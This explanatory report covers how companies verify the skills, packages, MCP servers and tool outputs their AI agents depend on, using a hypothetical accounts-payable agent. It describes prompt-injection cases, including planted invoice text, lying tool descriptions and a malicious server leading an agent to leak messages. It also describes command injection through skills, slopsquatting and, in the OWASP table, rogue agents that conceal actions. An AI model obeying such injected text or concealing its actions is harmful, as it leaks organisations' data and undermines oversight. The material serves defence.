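# Verifying Dependencies and Tool Outputs in Enterprise AI Agents

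## How an enterprise agent works and what it takes on trust

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool, the software calls it, the model reads the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Companies and public bodies use agents to read mail, query databases, install software and change records. Nearly all of this work requires components that other people wrote and often operate. Verifying dependencies and tool outputs means checking those components, and the data they return, before the agent acts on them.

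For decades, software teams have checked the packages they install, and many of their methods also apply to agents. Agents add new things to check, because a sentence in an email or a tool's description can now change what a program does.

A tool is a function or service that an agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment system. Tool output is whatever the tool returns, and it is added to the text the model reads. A dependency is any outside component the agent needs, including software packages, data services and the model itself.

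Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the standard, either on the user's own machine or as a remote service. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version in July, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of users. The monitoring company Honeycomb gave a more concrete figure in the same announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run each month.

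Agents also use skills, which are installable bundles of written instructions, often with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. In March 2026, ClawHub, the largest public registry, held 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). About 44% of the skills contained executable code, and the rest contained only written instructions for a model to follow.

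### The loop, step by step

A hypothetical manufacturer runs an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads invoices from a shared mailbox, extracts the figures with a skill, looks up each supplier through a remote MCP server, and drafts payments for a clerk to release.

1. The clerk asks for payments against the day's invoices. The host, which is the application that runs the model, places this request in the model's context, the whole body of text the model reads before it produces anything. The company's standing instructions and the tool descriptions are already there.
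2. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it names the mailbox tool and the invoice folder.
3. The host carries out the call. The model itself executes nothing, and this gap between the model's text and the host's action is where a company can insert a check.
4. The host adds the output to the context. An email from a supplier now sits below the clerk's request.
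5. The model reads the entire context again, email included, and produces the next call: the extraction skill, then the supplier lookup, then the payment draft. When it produces a closing message instead of a call, the loop stops.

The tool descriptions in step 1 come from whoever runs the server. *Tools* (2026), the part of the current Model Context Protocol specification that governs this exchange, has the host's client ask the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments. The specification classes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them based on its own understanding of the context. So the company that sells the supplier database writes part of the text that guides the manufacturer's agent.

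A skill's instruction file documents commands with blanks in them, which the agent fills from the user's request or from outside content. According to Li and colleagues, the host then runs the finished command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, captures whatever the skill prints, and adds that to the context too.

### Why the model has no boundary between data and instructions

Databases once had a similar-looking problem. An attacker typed a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and the database executed it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the fix for databases does not work for language models. A parameterised query sends the command and the customer's data separately, so the database engine can never treat the data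 as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the clerk's request and the supplier's email.

Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, or mark outside content with tags. David C sees these measures as attempts to separate instructions from other content in a technology that does not distinguish between them. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close this gap, and says more firmly that current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt. He therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. Doing so by planting text in content the agent will read is called indirect prompt injection. In his view, designers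 should assume that the worst outcome is as bad as giving the attacker the tools directly.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. But the host also combines every server's contributions in one context, where they are no longer separated. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server at the same time. The malicious server never accessed WhatsApp, but its tool descriptions made the agent fetch the user's messages and expose them.

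### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

The manufacturer could have used a script instead of an agent. A developer would have written each call to open a folder, read certain columns, look up a supplier number and insert a row in the payments table. A colleague would have reviewed the calls, and the script would have made the same ones every night. An invoice in an unexpected layout would have made the script fail, which is inconvenient but fairly safe.

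An agent chooses which component to call and writes the arguments at run time, partly from text that strangers sent. Even a reviewer who has read all of the extraction skill therefore cannot know in advance which command the agent will run.

Li and colleagues tested 200 skills drawn at random from those that an automated screen had flagged as possibly exploitable, running each with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They planted a harmless test command in the outside content that the agent processed, in a field such as a destination city. The command ran for 97 of the 200 skills. In 95 of those cases, the agent had copied the planted text directly into its command line, and the shell, the program that interprets commands, executed it before the skill started. When the researchers repeated the runs with a tool that passes arguments as literal text, only 10 of the 97 attacks still succeeded.

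Their manual review had already found no exploitable flaw of the kind the screen looks for in 56 of those 97 skills. Vetting those 56 and correctly approving them would not have protected a company against this attack. The headline rate is not a reliable guide to current products, because GPT-4o mini was a small and dated model by 2026, and the larger GPT-4o, tried on five skills, refused values that were recognisably code. Values that look like ordinary arguments are harder to refuse. In the pilot runs, GPT-4o mini tended to rewrite a suspicious city name but passed on web addresses and dates unchanged.

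The agent runs everything under the organisation's credentials. The NSA notes that users of the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. The remedy in principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. This is hard to apply when nobody knows beforehand which calls the task will require.

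Combining tools adds risk. In a March 2026 post on how servers describe their tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers argue that the risk of a tool, such as one for searching email, depends on the whole session rather than on the tool alone. They borrow a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. The accounts-payable agent has all three: it holds bank details, reads mail from anyone, and composes text and sends it to another company's server with every supplier lookup.

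This gives the agent a larger attack surface than the old script, which an attacker could subvert only by altering its code or finding a flaw in it. An attacker can also subvert the agent by publishing a skill, writing a tool description, taking over a supplier database or, with no access at all, sending an email to the invoice address. The NSA's list of risks particular to MCP includes agents calling new tools at run time and one agent assuming that another's output is valid. For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to the joint government guidance of April 2026.

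### Five things taken on trust

First, the manufacturer trusts the code it has installed, namely the extraction skill and the packages that skill needs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an install-and-run model in the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Publishing a skill there required no review, signature or statement of what the skill would access, and installed skills ran with the agent's full system privileges. According to the MCP maintainers, most applications that connect to servers similarly treat anything a user has installed as trusted, with no finer distinctions.

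The agent also trusts tool descriptions. The model uses them to choose tools, but nothing guarantees that a description matches the tool's code. Bhardwaj points out that MCP servers declare the types of their inputs and outputs but not what they need access to, so a server that offers to search files may also run arbitrary commands. Servers can attach hints, such as that a tool only reads data, but the MCP maintainers warn, "An untrusted server can lie." The specification therefore requires applications not to rely on these hints unless they come from a trusted server, which leaves open how a server comes to be trusted.

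The manufacturer also takes on trust who runs the remote server and how it behaves. It cannot inspect code on another company's machine. Nor can it rely on the server's name, because the specification does not guarantee that names are unique and advises against using them to tell servers apart. According to the NSA, an operator can often change what a connected server does, or which data it reaches, without anyone having to approve it again.

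The agent's design also assumes that a tool's output contains no instructions. But an invoice or supplier record can contain instructions for the model, hidden in white text on a white page or in a notes field that nobody reads. An agent that passes its results to another agent can pass these instructions on too.

Last, the manufacturer trusts that the output is true. MCP helps a little with this. A server may publish a schema for its results, and the specification recommends that applications validate results against it, but a schema covers only their form. In the specification's example, a weather tool must return a number for the temperature, so 22.5 passes validation even on a freezing day. A bank account number of the right length also passes, no matter who owns the account.

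### What "verified" can mean

A vendor who advertises a verified skill may be claiming authenticity, integrity, safety or correctness, and buyers tend to assume the strongest claim. Authenticity concerns who made the component. The evidence is a signature, a certificate or, more fully, provenance, which is a record of who built the component, from what source and by what process. Integrity concerns whether the component has changed since some reference point. The usual method is pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version, preferably by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Safety concerns what the component does when it runs, including anything nobody asked it to do. Correctness concerns whether its answer is right.

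A digital signature over a file can establish both authenticity and integrity, so people often confuse the two. With a remote server, an agent can confirm authenticity without confirming integrity. A valid certificate shows that the agent has reached the supplier-data company, but the company may have rewritten its lookup tool the night before.

An integrity check does not show that a skill is safe. Pinning a malicious skill by its hash guarantees only that the manufacturer gets the same malicious skill every time. Bhardwaj notes that MCPShield, a tool that records hashes of MCP server configurations, detects tampering but does not analyse behaviour. Evidence of safety is also weaker than evidence of integrity, because a hash either matches or does not, while a scanner reports only what it finds. Bhardwaj quotes Cisco's documentation for its own skill scanner, which acknowledges that "no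 findings does not mean no risk".

A safe component can still give wrong output. Suppose the extraction skill opens only the invoice it receives and makes no network connection, but misses a decimal point and reads £1,250.00 as £125,000. It would pass every security check. The reverse case, a functional counterfeit, is worse. It returns the same correct output as the genuine component but also does something forbidden, such as copying each invoice to an outside address. A clerk who compares the extracted figures with the originals would find no errors.

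### Attackers and honest faults

The manufacturer would be wrong to trust either of those skills, but only the counterfeit is the work of an attacker. Both kinds have been found in practice. Bhardwaj describes the ClawHavoc campaign of January and February 2026, in which attackers published hundreds of skills to the OpenClaw marketplace to steal credentials from developers' machines. Li and colleagues excluded malware from their study and looked for mistakes. They confirmed 315 ClawHub skills in which the computer could execute text supplied by an agent. Thirteen of these showed an automatic warning sign of malice, but reviewers inspected and cleared them all.

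The right check depends on whether a fault is honest or malicious. Honest faults occur whether or not anyone is checking, so a company that samples a few hundred extracted invoices learns roughly how often the skill misreads one. But an attacker who learns about the sampling can tamper only with the invoices it is likely to miss. Attackers can also exploit honest faults. In the study by Li and colleagues, the skill's author never intends harm, and the harm begins when a stranger sends content that exploits the author's mistake or an unsafe command line written by the agent.

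### Where the five points fall in OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of security risks that many companies use as a baseline. In December 2025 it added one for agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced the list's ten entries and linked most of them to an incident. OWASP sorts the entries by what goes wrong, so they match the five points of trust only loosely, and OWASP did not do the matching itself.

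| OWASP entry | What the announcement describes | Nearest point of trust |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts made assistants leak data (EchoLeak) | No instructions in an output |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Agents turned legitimate tools to destructive ends (Amazon Q) | Tool description; no instructions in an output |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let agents exceed their scope | None directly; it enlarges the damage from all five |
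| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Attackers poisoned components at run time (GitHub MCP exploit) | Installed code; tool description; remote server |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural language led to remote code execution (AutoGPT) | Installed code; no instructions in an output |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changed behaviour long afterwards (Gemini memory attack) | No instructions in an output; truth of an output |
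| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Spoofed messages misdirected groups of agents | Identity of a remote party |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread through automated pipelines | Truth of an output |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations led people to approve harmful actions | Truth of an output, as a person reads it |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Agents concealed things and acted on their own (Replit) | None; the fault lies in the agent |

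The entry on supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers most of what a company can check before the agent starts work, while the other entries mostly concern what happens once it is running. The list also covers problems that don't involve an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of tool misuse, along with poisoned inputs. However, ordinary wrong answers from a tool have no entry of their own. If the supplier database returns last year's bank details and the agent drafts a payment to a closed account, the closest entry is cascading failures, which describes an error that has already spread.

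## Listing and vetting the packages and skills an agent is given

A company can only vet components it knows about, so vetting starts with an inventory. For ordinary software, the inventory is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components a system contains or calls. The programs that generate one read manifest files, in which programmers name the packages their code needs, and lockfiles, which record the exact version of each. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main standard formats.

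This method does not work for skills, because an author can create a dependency just by writing a sentence. For example, a skill might tell the agent to convert a total with the currency skill and then look up the supplier. The agent then depends on another skill and a remote service, but neither appears in a manifest. A generator that finds no manifest produces an empty list, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the skill has no dependencies.

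### What package lists leave out

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how many dependencies are missed. They built an analyser that reads a skill's scripts and the header and prose of its instruction file, and collects every mention that might be a dependency. An install command counts as strong evidence, but a bare package name counts only if the package exists in a public registry and the surrounding text treats it as a requirement, which keeps out examples and troubleshooting tips. The analyser sorts the confirmed dependencies into packages, other skills and remote services. It then searches each package and skill for further dependencies, but records remote services without searching them.

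To test the analyser, two researchers labelled the 1,586 dependencies in 500 skills by hand. The analyser found 98% of them, and 92% of what it reported was correct, for an F1 score (a combined measure of those two rates) of 0.95. Five package-based generators scored between 0.18 and 0.25, mainly because they cannot list skills or services. On packages alone, the best of them, Microsoft's sbom-tool, scored 0.58 against the analyser's 0.93. The exact margin may not hold elsewhere, because the same team built the analyser and the test, and chose the sample so that every kind of dependency was well represented.

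The team then ran the analyser on 1,434,046 skills, about 87% of those listed on 6 June 2026 by SkillsMP, an index of public skill files on GitHub. Of the skills analysed, 36.6% had at least one dependency. Remote services were the most common kind (22.3% of skills), ahead of packages (15.5%) and other skills (8.9%). Only 1.4% of skills had any header field for declaring dependencies.

Skills can also bring in packages that they don't name, by reusing other skills. Among skills with dependencies, 22.4% acquire packages only in this way. For example, 1,495 skills name rimraf, a package that deletes files, and another 5,160 inherit it without naming it. One web-design skill names three other skills and no packages, but it brings in 1,754 packages. That case is extreme, and the median skill inherits only half as many components as it names.

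Skills can also inherit known threats through their dependencies. The researchers found 29 skills that reach an MCP server with a publicly reported vulnerability or malicious behaviour, 27 of them only through another skill. They also searched for text patterns associated with attacks, such as commands that download and run a remote script. Depending on the pattern, 60% to 78% of the affected skills matched only through a dependency. Most of these matches are unconfirmed, but a reviewer who opens only the top-level skill would miss them.

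### An inventory for the accounts-payable agent

The manufacturer's inventory therefore needs rows that a package scanner would not produce. The manufacturer's extraction skill might call a second skill to convert currencies, and that second skill might install its own package.

| Component | Where the evidence is | What to record | Would a package scanner list it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice extraction skill | Installed folder | Repository, path, content hash | No |
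| PDF-reading package | The skill's manifest | Exact version, hash | Yes |
| Currency skill | A sentence in the extraction skill's instructions | Repository, path, content hash | No |
| Number-format package | An install command in the currency skill's instructions | Exact version, hash | Probably not |
| Supplier lookup | The host's settings | Operator, address, tool descriptions, data sent | No |
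| Mailbox and payment tools | The host's settings | Operator, version, permissions | Only packages that run locally |
| Language model | The host's settings | Provider, exact model version | No |

The company can pin the items in the first four rows by hash, but not the remote supplier lookup. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill developers keep a record, similar to a lockfile, of the version, source repository and path of everything a skill reuses. Until developers do, the company has to build these rows itself.

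### Identifying the publisher

After listing the components, a reviewer first establishes who publishes each one. A component's name is a poor guide to its publisher. In the SkillsMP collection, 58.7% of skills share a name with at least one other, and nearly all the shared names refer to files with different contents. The reviewer therefore needs the publishing account, repository and path in addition to the name.

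A link to a repository is also only a claim by whoever wrote the listing. Pluto Security (2026) described a campaign on Open VSX, a registry of code editor extensions, in which attackers republished legitimate extensions with small malicious changes. Many copies named the genuine project's repository, although an unrelated account had published them. It is safer for the reviewer to start from the project's own website or repository and follow its link to the official listing.

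An established name can also pass to someone else. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user reported that a malicious extension had taken the name of one he already had. He said Cursor scanned the new extension, found nothing wrong and installed it while copying over his old setup. This is one user's unconfirmed report, but checking only the name would miss such a replacement.

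Identifying the publisher proves at most that a component came from the expected account, not that the account's owner is honest or still controls it.

### Checking signatures and build provenance

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software without having to guard a long-lived signing key. The developer logs in through an identity provider and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Developers can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

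The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades the provenance that comes with a component. Build level 0 provides no guarantees. Level 1 requires a provenance record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record, and level 3 requires the service to isolate builds well enough that the people running them cannot forge the record.

The reviewer checks the signature, compares the file's hash with the one in the record, and confirms that the source repository and build process are the expected ones. Without that last check, the others give almost no protection, because anyone can obtain valid provenance for a repository of their own. None of the levels covers how the software behaves. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, points out that a malicious skill built at level 3 is as well attested as a harmless one.

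Provenance also doesn't show that anyone authorised the release. A post on the personal blog Arrange Act Assert, *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, describes a worm that used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Every malicious version displayed valid provenance, because the records correctly identified where the builds had run. The post advises maintainers to fill in an optional npm setting and add a matching rule on GitHub, which together limit releases to an approved branch of the code.

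That setting is part of trusted publishing, which npm introduced so that maintainers would not have to store passwords that a thief could steal. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that a maintainer registers an organisation, a repository and a workflow file with npm. The workflow then proves its identity to npm when it publishes, and npm refuses releases from any other workflow.

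Bloom Security found that npm recognised the repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. According to Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, this left more than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million combined downloads, open to attack. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. The figures are Bloom's, and the article doesn't name any package that attackers took over.

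Names are risky because their owners can give them up. GitHub (2026) described this danger in April 2026 for the tokens that workflows use to log in to cloud providers. If an owner abandoned a repository or organisation name, a stranger who registered it could obtain tokens with the same identity as the old ones. The stranger might then get into a cloud account that still trusted the old name. GitHub began adding permanent numbers to the tokens of new repositories more than five months before the npm fix. If the npm flaw worked in the same way, an attacker needed no stolen password, and the malicious release would probably have carried genuine provenance under the expected name.

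Rejecting every package that lacks provenance would exclude some that were carefully published. GitHub notes that npm provenance is unavailable for packages built from private repositories. In *publishing securely on npm*, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rates publishing from a maintainer's own machine with strong two-factor authentication as the most secure method for many projects, particularly security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. Such a release has no attestation from a build service, so a reviewer has to rely more on the publisher's identity and on the later checks.

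### Pinning by hash

Once the reviewer has accepted a file, the company pins it by hash. It has to pin inherited packages too. Axios, a widely used npm package that attackers once compromised, is a dependency of 3,413 of the skills that Jia and colleagues examined, and 98% of these skills inherit it from another skill. The researchers traced the problem to install instructions that don't specify a version, so each machine installs whichever one it is offered.

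A pin guarantees integrity, but it also preserves old flaws. In the ClawHub registry, Li and colleagues found 1,350 exact version pins in Python skills that pointed to a version with a known vulnerability. About 86% of these pins came from five authors who had copied the complete package list of an operating system. One author pasted the same 127-line list into 40 skills.

### Holding back new releases

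Companies eventually have to update the versions they have pinned, and they are most exposed to a malicious release when they do. For around 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered malicious versions of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the software consultancy Thoughtworks, the code collected information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor, and up to 5,000 users may have been affected. Uninstalling the extension often did not remove the attackers' access. Thoughtworks, which reported the attack second-hand, doesn't explain how the malicious versions got into the marketplace, so it is unclear whether a signature check would have caught them.

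A waiting period would have worked regardless of how they got in. A company that took no release less than three days old would never have installed these versions, because somebody else raised the alarm in time. But a week without a reported problem doesn't prove that a release is safe, and code that stays dormant for a month will outlast the delay. Waiting also relies on other people installing or examining new releases early.

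Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes. For the typical company, this delay looks small compared with how long known vulnerabilities are ordinarily left unfixed. Li and colleagues counted cases where ClawHub authors published skills with a vulnerability that was already public. The vulnerability had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version already existed in 98.6% of cases. A seven-day hold would have added about 1% to that median.

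However, the median doesn't help when attackers start exploiting a flaw on the day it becomes public. Thoughtworks therefore recommends a short review window with a fast lane for urgent, verified security patches. Attackers could abuse the fast lane by labelling a poisoned release as an urgent fix. A sensible rule would open it only when an independent advisory names both the flaw and the version that fixes it, and would still require the provenance check, scan and sandbox run. For an agent that handles bank details, a hold of several days with this exception seems better than immediate updates or long delays.

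### Scanning code and written instructions

A scan compares package versions with databases of known vulnerabilities and searches the skill's code for dangerous operations, but it must also cover the skill's written instructions. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills have risky install commands in their instruction files, compared with about 40 that have them in their install scripts. A typical risky command downloads a script from the internet and runs it without anyone reading it first. The host does not run install scripts automatically, but the model reads the instruction file every time it uses the skill and may run the command.

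Simple pattern matching produces many false alarms. For the download-and-run command, 95% of matches under an installation heading were genuine, compared with only 48% elsewhere in the file. A pattern meant to catch commands that expose secrets accounted for 2,232 of the 3,440 skills flagged, mostly because it matched security warnings and placeholders.

A language model can filter out false alarms, but it can also discard real flaws. When the researchers had a model judge 848 skills with suspicious code, showing it the whole function each time, the share of real flaws among the cases it kept rose from 37% to 66.5%, but it discarded more than a third of the real flaws. The researchers ended up reviewing every case by hand.

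Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify, his scanner for malicious skills, on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and flagged none of the harmless ones. It found only four of the eight skills with names chosen to resemble well-known ones, and it missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one. A scanner cannot detect either trick from a skill's contents, nor can it tell whether an attacker registered a package name that a model had invented. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real installations would be a harder test, since legitimate skills routinely run other programs and use the network.

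The scanner is itself a dependency. Thoughtworks reports that TeamPCP, a group tracked by the security firm Wiz, compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and LiteLLM, a gateway through which software reaches language models. In each case the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems. Companies often give scanners access to source code and secrets, and a model gateway normally stores the access keys for the models. Both belong in the inventory with their own pinned versions and waiting periods, and the scanner should run on a machine without production credentials.

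### Running the component in a sandbox

Next, the reviewer runs the component in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no real harm. To test the extraction skill, the reviewer gives it sample invoices and a file of fake passwords, blocks its network access, and records which files it opens and which addresses it tries to contact. The skill fails if it opens the password file, even if it extracts the invoice figures correctly.

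Packages should also be installed inside the sandbox, because they can run scripts as they install. npm has an option to disable these scripts, but GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warns that a package fetched directly from a Git repository can still run code by changing which program npm uses for Git. A newer option blocks such packages, but it is off by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

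A test run can provide strong evidence that a component is harmful, but it can't show that the component is safe beyond the inputs and conditions tested. Malicious code can stay inactive until a set date, hide its behaviour when it detects a sandbox, or download its harmful part later. An incomplete set-up can also make a dangerous skill look safe. In the live-agent test by Li and colleagues, the planted command reached the dangerous operation in 18 skills but failed to execute because a required package was missing. Some of these attacks might have succeeded if all the required packages had been installed.

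### Deciding which findings should block approval

The reviewer may now have hundreds of warnings and must decide which ones matter. The ClawHub study offers the best evidence so far because it followed warnings from the scan to attempted exploitation. Li and colleagues screened all 48,682 skills in the registry in March 2026 and reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand. They then tried to exploit 40 of those cases in a sandbox, in addition to the live-agent tests.

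The headline percentages have different denominators. The scan could determine exact package versions for only 3,128 skills, about 6% of the registry. Of these, 1,555 (49.7%, though the paper reports 49.6%) used a version with a known vulnerability. Of those 1,555 skills, 1,217 (78.3%) had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the author published the skill, and in 47 (3.0%), input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function.

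The table below shows the counts as rates per 1,000 skills. The first column of figures covers skills whose package versions the scan could determine, and the second covers the whole registry.

| Finding | Per 1,000 skills with known package versions | Per 1,000 skills in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Scan can determine package versions | 1,000 | 64 |
| Uses a version with a known vulnerability | 497 | 32 |
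| A vulnerability was public at publication | 389 | 25 |
| Skill loads a vulnerable package when it runs | 200 | 13 |
| Agent's input can reach the vulnerable function | 15 | 1 |
| Skill's own code flagged as dangerous | Not reported | 17 |
| Skill's own code confirmed as exploitable | Not reported | 6 |

A team that received 1,000 skills with known package versions would therefore see warnings on 497 of them, but only about 15 would have a vulnerability that an attacker could reach. The 3.0% applies only to flagged skills, and applying it to all 1,000 would wrongly give about 30. One table in the paper divides the same 47 skills by 1,419 flagged skills and gets 3.3%, which makes no practical difference. Only five of the 47 had a type of flaw that is especially dangerous for an agent, such as one that lets an attacker run code. Many of the others had flaws that could only crash a program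 or make it hang.

Most warnings don't indicate a real risk because the skill never uses the vulnerable code. Only 24% of skill-vulnerability pairs involved a package that the skill loads when it runs. In the rest, the skill's author had often listed a package but never used it, or needed it only for development.

The 78.3% figure is less reliable than it looks because some of the vulnerable versions were not the author's choice. When an author names a package without a version, the scanner fills in a current one. Among versions that authors had pinned, the share was 57.1%. Both figures are high compared with npm, where an earlier study found that 93% of vulnerabilities became public only after the package was already in use. Six months later, authors had released updates for 55% of the affected skills, but had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases.

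Flaws in a skill's own code deserve more attention than vulnerable dependencies. In the sandbox, the researchers exploited 21 of the 22 code flaws they tried, but none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies. One skill sent passages from an e-book to a language model, asked it for a short program to find the chapters, and ran whatever code it returned. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book and have the skill run the attacker's code with access to the user's credentials.

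The researchers chose cases to cover different kinds of flaw and fed the hostile input straight to the skill, so the 21 of 22 is not a rate for the whole registry. The attack was much less reliable with a live agent in between. Of the 200 skills in that test, 70 had a confirmed flaw in their own code, and the planted command reached and triggered that flaw in only 10. The right-hand column of the table gives a fairer comparison, in which confirmed flaws in skills' own code were between six and seven times as common as reachable flaws in their packages. The count of code flaws involves some judgement, since the two reviewers agreed only moderately on which ones were real. They disagreed mainly over whether the agent or the company sets certain values.

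The manufacturer should not approve the extraction skill if there is a confirmed path from invoice text to a dangerous operation in the skill, or if invoice text can reach a vulnerable package function whose flaw allows code to run or data to leak. Vulnerable packages that the skill never loads can wait for the next routine update, but the company should delete them where it can, because a later version of the skill might use them.

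### Approving a component

An approval record should list the approver, the exact hash of the package or skill, its purpose and the access granted. Thoughtworks argues that the team using a tool should be responsible for this decision, while security specialists set common standards. An approval shows that someone accepted the evidence for one version and one use, and it lapses when either changes.

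The access a skill is given matters as much as whether its code passes review. Li and colleagues examined 264 of the skills with exploitable code and found that 46% both read a secret and used the network in the same code, so a single injected command could steal a credential. The extraction skill only needs to open an invoice and return figures. If the manufacturer gives it no network access and no passwords, a flaw that every earlier check missed can do much less damage.

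### Formally verified skills

The checks described so far yield partial evidence, whereas formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that a skill cannot exceed the access it has declared. Let D be the set of things the skill declares it may do, such as reading files in one folder, and E the set of things its code can actually do. An analyser estimates E without running the code, erring on the side of including too much. If E is contained in this estimate, Ê, and Ê is contained in D, then the skill cannot do anything it has not declared.

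Bhardwaj proves a theorem of this kind for SkillFortify, using four levels of access: none, read, write and administer. He distinguishes it from malware detection. The theorem covers only behaviour that his model represents, and it does not protect against a deceptive name or a harmful program that a skill downloads after passing inspection. In his experiments, tracing how data flows through a skill caught no malicious skill that simple pattern matching had missed.

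Metere, whose consultancy publishes an agent framework called enclawed, proposes a fuller scheme with three methods. The first is the script analysis described above, which fails any skill whose scripts build and run new code, because the analyser has to assume that such code could do anything. The second covers the model, whose behaviour nobody can prove. All tool calls pass through one function in the host, which blocks any call of a type the skill has not declared. The third searches possible sequences of calls for one that changes something without leaving a matching log entry. The skill comes with its proofs, and the host repeats the checks before loading it, so the company need not trust the skill's author.

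In one of Metere's worked examples, the analysis shows that a web-summary skill writes to a cache folder although it declared only reading and network access. The same check would expose a counterfeit extraction skill that declared no network use but secretly sent invoices to an outside address.

Metere's released software is weaker than the theory. It searches scripts for a list of text patterns, which can miss things, so E may no longer be contained in Ê and the argument fails at its first step. With D declared capabilities and sequences of K calls, the third method has to search (D + 1)^K cases. Ten capabilities and eight calls give about 214 million cases, which a computer can manage. But Metere's argument assumes sequences of about 100 calls, which give more than 10^104 cases. A specialised solver can avoid listing them one by one, but the default version does not include such a solver.

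The proof that combines the three methods also has a gap. Metere defines a skill as contained if the model never requests an undeclared capability, even in a call that the host refuses. But the host can't stop the model from making such a request; it can only refuse it. The argument does support the narrower claim that no undeclared capability takes effect, which is the claim that matters to a company.

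Even a perfect proof would depend on the skill's declaration, and Metere's scheme allows a skill to declare more access than it needs. A skill that declares access to every file and the whole internet therefore passes easily. Metere also assumes that the host software is correct, and he lists remaining risks: a model can leak secrets in an ordinary message, conditions can change between approval and action, and someone can trick or pressure a person into approving a bad request. Formal verification is therefore most useful for small scripts with narrow declarations, such as the extraction skill.

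Under Metere's scheme, a host stops requiring human approval for irreversible actions once a skill has been verified and the actions fall within its declaration. A verified payment skill is allowed to make payments, and its proof is equally valid if the money goes to the wrong account. Verification would therefore be a poor reason to remove the clerk from accounts payable.

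## Checking dependencies the agent picks for itself

The vetting described so far depends on someone proposing a component and a reviewer having time to examine it. An agent with permission to install software can act without either. If a supplier switches to an invoice format that the extraction skill cannot read, the accounts-payable agent may search for a converter, choose one, install it and run it within a minute, before anyone at the manufacturer knows the agent needed one.

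The agent chooses dependencies based on names it learned in training, publishers' documentation of their own components, and listings that almost anyone can add to, all of which attackers can exploit.

### Names the model invents

Language models sometimes write an install command for a package that does not exist. The command fails harmlessly unless somebody has registered the name. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks models for code, notes the package names they invent, and publishes malware under those names. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on npm or on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, because neither registry reviews a package when it is first uploaded.

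In a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against both live registries in November. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, fell within that range, so the old gap has closed. But the best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024. Churilov cut his earlier rates by about a fifth, partly because he had counted correct import statements as invented names when the module name differed from the package name. He also measured single answers, whereas an agent that sees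 an install command fail may correct itself.

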